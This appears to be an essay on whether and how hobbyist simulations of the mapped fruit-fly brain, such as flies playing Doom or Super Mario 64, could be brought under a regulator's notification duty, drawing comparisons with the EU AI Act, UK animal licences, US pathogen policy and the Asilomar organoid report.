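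Alex Wormuth's simulated fly plays the shooting game Doom. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the program converts the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program also stimulates two dopamine cells of a type that signals punishment in living flies. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes this as a reinforcement learning loop. However, the simulated fly can learn from this stimulation only if the code also changes some connections in response, so a board would have to read the code to check whether it does.

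Jessica Paquette used the map to play Super Mario 64, and Mario jumps about and keeps bumping into walls. According to Paquette, the AI model GPT Astra wrote all of the code. People who could not have written a brain simulation can now ask an AI model for one, and they may not know what is in it.

Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked at the source code he could find and concluded that most of the programs don't run a full loop from the senses, through the connectome, to movement. In some, the maker has trained a very flexible program on top of the connectome, and this add-on could produce most of the behavior, as in the digital sphinx. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber makes little use of what it sees. In others, the maker has trained the connectome itself by backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting artificial neural networks, so the connection strengths are no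 longer those the researchers measured. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in both cases.

Another shortcut is to script the body, as Eon also did for its fly. DesktopFly, an on-screen fly for the Mac, combines simulated circuits with senses, joints and behaviour that its maker modelled separately. Its brain wiring comes from FlyWire, a map of a female fly's brain, and its brain-to-leg wiring comes from MaleCNS, which maps a male.

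Mineault considers a full loop through an intact connectome still a "research-grade problem", though some hobbyists are experimenting with more realistic learning and behaviour. The following month, the Santa Cruz group published a serious attempt at such a loop with its untrained fly, but a hand-written rule computed the turns.

Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. He was responding partly to people online who feared that hobbyists were torturing a simulated animal. The faults he found in the code are strong evidence against an upload but weaker evidence against sentience, because a brain could in principle feel something without controlling anything. Still, most of these programs give no particular reason to think that they feel anything.

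Matt Webb, a technology writer, also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but the craze made him uneasy. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) gives two reasons. The map comes from something that was alive and captures part of what made it a fly. It might also be an ancestor of future sentient software, if engineers base AI on a brain that already works. He worries that people who treat a simulated fly as a joke will treat a simulated cat the same way.

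Webb says it would be absurd to stop the experiments, given the millions of living flies scientists have used, but he wants people to begin practising some respect. A notification duty could not make anyone respectful, but it might make people spend a few minutes considering what they are about to run.

### Five moments when notice could fall due

Birch would count simulations of adult flies as sentience candidates if they showed the relevant behaviour. A rule requiring someone to notify a regulator about adult fly simulations would have had to say who must give notice and when. The September programs suggest at least five possible moments.

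The first possible trigger for notification is publication of the map. This duty would be the easiest to enforce, because a few well-known institutions made the map and one notice would have covered everything that followed. But the publication date is not obvious, because a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), had described the same map, with 166,691 neurons, eleven months before the publicity. A regulator who learned of it from the September headlines would have been almost a year late. The notice would also have contained no information about any simulation, since a map produces no activity.

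A duty to notify when downloading a connectome would produce far more notices but hardly any more information. Many downloaders are biologists who want to look up a few neurons, and anyone who wanted to avoid the duty could get a copy from a friend.

The duty to notify would be better triggered by running the map, because the program then has activity that might matter. But the simplest fly models are silent until something stimulates them, so a person could have to notify a regulator about a run with no activity. Researchers also run the same model thousands of times with small changes, so the duty would have to apply only to the first run of each model, and somebody would have to define what counts as a new model.

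If the model has a body, researchers can look for the behaviours that Birch treats as evidence of sentience. His proposal covers emulations that move through a virtual environment, which raises the question of whether Mario counts as a fly's body. Mario has neither wings nor six legs, and in Paquette's program button presses replace the fly's muscles. A rule could avoid arguments about anatomy by applying to any network whose output changes its later input. That would cover networks connected to Mario, Minecraft or a robot, and exclude a network that only receives a recorded stimulus.

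The last point at which a duty to notify could begin is when someone adds learning. This would cover the fewest programs, including those most likely to show learned avoidance, one of Birch's markers. For example, it would be worth asking about the Doom fly's dopamine cells. But a rule triggered only by learning would miss an emulation that could feel pain but not remember it.

It is also unclear who should receive the notice, because the hobbyists live in different countries, most don't belong to an institution with an ethics committee, and no country has a regulator for brain simulations. Three existing laws and policies show how regulators have dealt with similar questions.

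### The EU's threshold for training compute

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose AI models to notify the European Commission. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Article 51). The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will (Article 52). The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

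With this threshold, both sides can usually know when the duty begins, because a company plans its training in advance and can calculate the number of operations. Any rule on brain simulation would benefit from the same clarity.

An untrained connectome would never trigger it, because its training compute is zero. Lowering the threshold would not help, since zero is below any threshold. Counting the computation used to run the model would hardly help either. By the 2025 survey's upper estimate, a simple model neuron needs about 40 operations per simulated millisecond. If every connection in the fly also carried ten spikes a second, at one operation each, the cost of one simulated second would be

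166,700 × 40 × 1,000 + 125,000,000 × 10 ≈ 8 billion operations

At that rate, the fly simulation would have to run for 10²⁵ / (8 × 10⁹) simulated seconds, or about 40 million simulated years, to reach the threshold.

The survey's estimate for a mouse is 5 to 10 quadrillion operations a second. At that rate, one simulated mouse would take about 30 to 60 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, many times longer than a mouse lives. These figures are rough, but even a large error would not change the conclusion.

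Ranking brain models by training compute may even put them in the wrong order of fidelity. A laboratory has to use computation to fit any neuron properties it cannot measure, and if it could measure them all, it would have nothing to fit. The most faithful emulation could therefore use the least training compute, while a network trained to imitate mouse videos, with no copied wiring, could use a great deal.

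The Act would also exclude the fly because a general-purpose model must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and Paquette's fly can't get past a wall when playing Mario. The Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, but only if they are general-purpose models.

### The UK's duty to report severity

In the UK, a scientist who experiments on protected animals needs a project licence that states how much suffering the work may cause. Condition 18, set out on the government's page *Project establishment licence*, requires the holder to keep within these severity limits and any other controls in the licence. If the limits or controls "appear to have been, or are likely to be, breached", the holder must make sure the Secretary of State is notified as soon as possible. Northern Ireland's condition is the same except that the notice goes to the Department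 of Health, whose *Standard Condition 18 Advice Note* (2026) says the wording is fixed for all licences.

Someone other than the project licence holder often notices the problem. *Personal licence standard conditions* therefore requires whoever carries out the procedure to tell the project licence holder as soon as possible, and the licence holder tells the government. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit's *Advice Note* includes a form for reporting breaches and says they can have causes such as human error. Under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, breaking a licence condition is a ground for changing or revoking the licence.

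None of this applies to the fly programs. The 1986 Act protects only living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so it doesn't cover living flies or simulated mice.

The words "appear" and "likely" would be useful in a rule on simulations. A scientist who sees a mouse suffering more than expected does not have to prove how much it suffers before reporting it. A board could similarly ask to hear about any simulated mouse that appears to guard an injury, and decide afterwards whether the copied wiring, the controller or the training produced the behaviour.

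The condition only works because every project starts with a stated limit. A licence for a simulated mouse would also need a limit, which could not refer to suffering because nobody could measure it. The licence might require that the model have no pathway for pain signals, that its connections stay fixed, and that no run last longer than ten simulated minutes. The holder would have to report any breach or likely breach of these limits. Someone without a licence would have no such limits, and so no duty to report.

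### US policy on unexpected results

The US rule is the closest to what a board would want when a program does something its makers did not expect. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced a 2024 policy. The new policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. Examples include making a virus spread more easily or resist treatment.

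Scientists may discover partway through a project that they have done this by accident. If at any time research may meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and, within 24 hours, notify the funding agency and the institution's designated contact and review committee. If research only has the potential to become dangerous in this way, the scientist should halt it, assess the risks and benefits with the committee, and inform the agency, though the policy doesn't say within how many hours.

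A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. They may also face further penalties under existing law. Under the policy, compliance is material to the government's decisions to pay, so an institution that knowingly gave false assurances could face a fraud claim.

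The policy is still being phased in. It gave funding agencies until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees and appoint a contact. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous stays in force until agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, announced on 28 July that the agency was working to implement the policy.

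A simulated fly involves no virus or other biological agent, so the reporting duty doesn't apply to it. The policy also doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The reporting duty covers people with federal funding, which most hobbyists don't have.

| | EU AI Act | UK animal licences | US pathogen policy |
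|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations in training a general-purpose model | Severity limits or other controls broken, or likely to be | Research that may meet the definition of dangerous |
| Deadline | Without delay, at most two weeks | As soon as possible | Halt at once, notify within 24 hours |
| Recipient | European Commission | Secretary of State, or the Department of Health in Northern Ireland | Funding agency, institutional contact and review committee |
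| Main penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Change or loss of the licence | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility |
| Why the fly programs escape | No training compute, or far too little, and not general-purpose | Not a protected animal | No biological agent |

A 24-hour deadline could be far too long for a fast simulation. Suppose a simulated mouse unexpectedly begins to guard its paw in a program that runs at ten times real time. If the laboratory notified the board 24 hours later without stopping the program, the mouse would have lived through ten more days.

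The US practice of halting first and reporting second therefore suits simulations well. Halting is also less disruptive than in a virus laboratory, where it may ruin the experiment. A modeller can save the program's state, pause it and continue from the same point if the board has no objection. The notice could safely take a week while the simulation is paused.

The penalty for failing to recognise a dangerous result would be harder to justify in brain simulation than in virology. Virologists can usually say what a more dangerous virus would look like, but a modeller may not know whether a twitch in a virtual leg is wound-tending or a bug. A board should therefore penalise concealment but not honest misjudgements.

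### What the Asilomar report proposes

Research on neural organoids, or lab-grown brain tissue, is closer to brain simulation than virology is. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to oversee it. The meeting's report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, describes the participants' proposal to define which combinations of size, complexity and function "should prompt mandatory ethical review rather than simple reporting".

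The report contains no such combination, and its recommendations don't include review triggers. It leaves defining thresholds to a parallel academic discussion, so that practical guidelines don't have to wait for that discussion, and it gives no number that a board could adopt.

The participants had some reason to hold back. They noted that scientists have no agreed marker of consciousness. They also noted that organoids can already contain one or two million neurons, comparable to a bee's brain, without the connections or sense organs that would make experience likely. A threshold set at a bee's neuron count would already apply to organoids that most participants thought were probably not sentient.

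The report makes a good case for collecting information before anyone agrees on thresholds. One working group complained that nobody knows how much organoid research is being done, because there is no central repository. Participants suggested comparing organoids with animals of known abilities and watching for signs such as sustained rhythms of activity. For brain simulations, a register of notices could provide the information needed for this kind of monitoring, and later for setting a better trigger.

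Most groups at the meeting preferred guidance to binding rules. They wanted a simple system that did not burden researchers, and warned that one could fail if it was "too bureaucratic, onerous, or too broad". Journals could require evidence of review and funders could make compliance a condition of grants, but the details had not been worked out. These requirements would reach professional laboratories, but almost none of the people who made flies play video games.

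### What a notice would ask

A useful notice would include the facts that decided the earlier cases: where the wiring came from, what the makers fitted, how the network connects to a body, whether it learns, and what tests the makers ran. The table shows how an imaginary hobbyist might answer for a simulated fly that plays a racing game.

| Question | The hobbyist's answer | What the board learns |
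|---|---|---|
| Whose wiring is it? | Adult male fly, MaleCNS version 1.0, all neurons, unedited | Species, sex, life stage and coverage |
| What did you fit, train or set by hand? | One value for synapse strength, and a trained network that turns neural activity into steering | The steering may come entirely from the trained network |
| What does it control, and what does it sense? | A car. It receives the brightness of the screen | There is a closed loop, with no signal for injury |
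| Do its connections change while it runs? | No | It can't form lasting memories |
| What tests did you run? | Fifty races. A shuffled network did as well after retraining | The fly's wiring made no measurable difference |

A board could read this in five minutes and close the file. The last answer matters most. A hobbyist who had not run the shuffled version could write "none", and the board would then at least know that the question was still open.

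The answer to the first question should be more precise than "a fruit fly". MRC-LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that 12% of the neurons in the male brain show wiring differences between the sexes, and fewer than 5% are specific to males or clearly different in form. Someone studying courtship with DesktopFly's mixture of male and female wiring could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The notice should therefore name each map and the part of the program that uses it.

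A board can check this answer easily. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one connection almost certainly changes the code. If the checksum of the hobbyist's wiring file matches that of the published map, the file is unedited. The board would still have to confirm that the program uses the file and doesn't alter the wiring after loading it, as a program trained by backpropagation would.

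Laboratories that build larger models should also say what they plan to add next, how many copies they expect to run and for how much simulated time, and whether the model has shown any marker of sentience. For each marker, they should say whether the training data included that behaviour. A notice would not require laboratories to wait for permission, as a review at each merge would.

Notification should probably be due before the first run in which copied wiring learns or runs in a closed loop with a body. People who only study a wiring map, or who run a network with neither feature, would not have to notify anyone. This rule would also exempt a simulated mouse brain that has no body and does not learn, which is hard to accept given Birch's warning about patients who cannot respond. For mice and other vertebrates, the duty should therefore begin with the first run of any model that has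 a working arousal system, with or without a body.

The trigger also needs a standard for uncertain cases. The US policy defines "has the potential" to cover outcomes that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", and excludes those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Under a similar definition, a laboratory would have to give notice if a competent modeller thought its new circuit might well produce sleep and waking, but not merely because nobody could rule it out.

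### The cost to open science

Vague wording in a rule can burden researchers as much as the paperwork. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who support tighter rules on pathogen research fear the new US policy will complicate matters instead of clarifying them. A duty to report any "brain-like" program would be similarly unclear, because it would arguably cover many of the artificial neural networks at a university.

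Even a clear rule could produce more notices than officials have time to read. If 300 people had each reported a fly simulation in September, an official spending half an hour on each report would have needed 150 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Nearly all of that time would have gone on simulations with trained add-ons and scripted bodies. The official could have done little with the information, because living flies have so little legal protection.

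The larger problem would be people hiding their work. Mineault could sort the September programs because many of their makers had published the code, and the Janelia map is useful partly because other groups can test it. If only published code led to questions from a regulator, some people would keep theirs private. The regulator would then receive a few notifications but lose the evidence needed to check them.

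The rule could reverse this incentive by treating publication as notice. A hobbyist would answer the five questions in a text file, publish it with the code and add a standard label so that regulators could search for it. Only people who kept their programs private would have to send a form. A company with trade secrets could file confidentially, as Birch proposes for his review panels.

AI-written code makes accurate answers harder to give. Someone who asked a model to build a fly that plays Mario may not know whether the model trained the wiring or wrote a script to press the buttons. An AI system that can write the program can probably also read it and draft the answers, though the draft might repeat a mistake in the code's comments. A regulator could supply a small program that checks the wiring file and runs the shuffled control.

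For fly simulations, notification should probably be voluntary for now. The notices would mainly show whether the questions work, and a regulator would rather find out that a question is confusing before using it for a simulated mouse. For vertebrates, the risk of suffering is more serious and few groups have the means to build a model, so a compulsory notice would be less of a burden and give more protection.

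### Enforcement on home computers

Nobody could enforce a duty to notify on every hobbyist. An ordinary laptop can easily perform the eight billion operations a second that a simple fly simulation needs, so running one leaves no unusual purchase or electricity bill for an inspector to notice. Copies of the map will remain on private disks even if Janelia takes it down.

Keeping code secret doesn't prevent copying for long, either. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how its writer, annoyed that a company had publicised a virtual fly without releasing its code, reproduced part of it in about three days using public brain code and the company's description.

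The penalties in the three existing laws would not deter such people much. A student who has no federal grant or animal licence can't lose either. A fine of up to €15 million would frighten a hobbyist, but it would be absurd for failing to report a fly simulation, and courts would be unlikely to impose anything close to it.

A regulator has more influence over the organisations that hobbyists depend on than over hobbyists themselves. The sites that host maps could show the five questions at the point of download. They could also make a notice part of the terms of use, much as Nintendo controls the use of its games. Webb notes that one program for playing Super Mario 64 makes users supply their own copy of the game, and that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome. Terms of use would bind the people who accept them, but would hardly bind those who get the file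 from someone else. It is too late to add such terms for MaleCNS.

Universities and companies are easier to reach. The US policy requires scientists to state in writing whether a proposal involves dangerous research, and allows the national review body to audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. A funder of neuroscience could ask for a similar statement about brain models and check a random sample. A laboratory would hesitate to give a false answer knowing it had a one-in-four chance of being audited.

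Simulations of mouse brains would be easier to police than those of fly brains, at least for some years. The survey estimates that a mouse brain needs roughly a million times as much computation as a fly brain. A fast home graphics processor performs just under 100 trillion operations a second, so even at perfect efficiency, simulating a mouse brain in real time would take 50 to 100 of them, or somewhat more. People who rent that much computing power have accounts with a provider, and a rule could require the provider to ask what program they are running.

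A hobbyist might still run the mouse simulation slowly on a single processor with enough memory, taking two or three months to simulate one day. If the simulated mouse felt anything, it would not notice the delay. Computing prices also keep falling, so a rule that relied on computing providers would gradually stop working.

The wiring map is harder to obtain than the computing power. Only a few organisations could afford to map a whole mouse brain, and a regulator could easily find them. The mapping would take years. The best time to agree on notices, download terms and a list of tests is during scanning, because once the map is published, anyone with the file can start a simulation at home.
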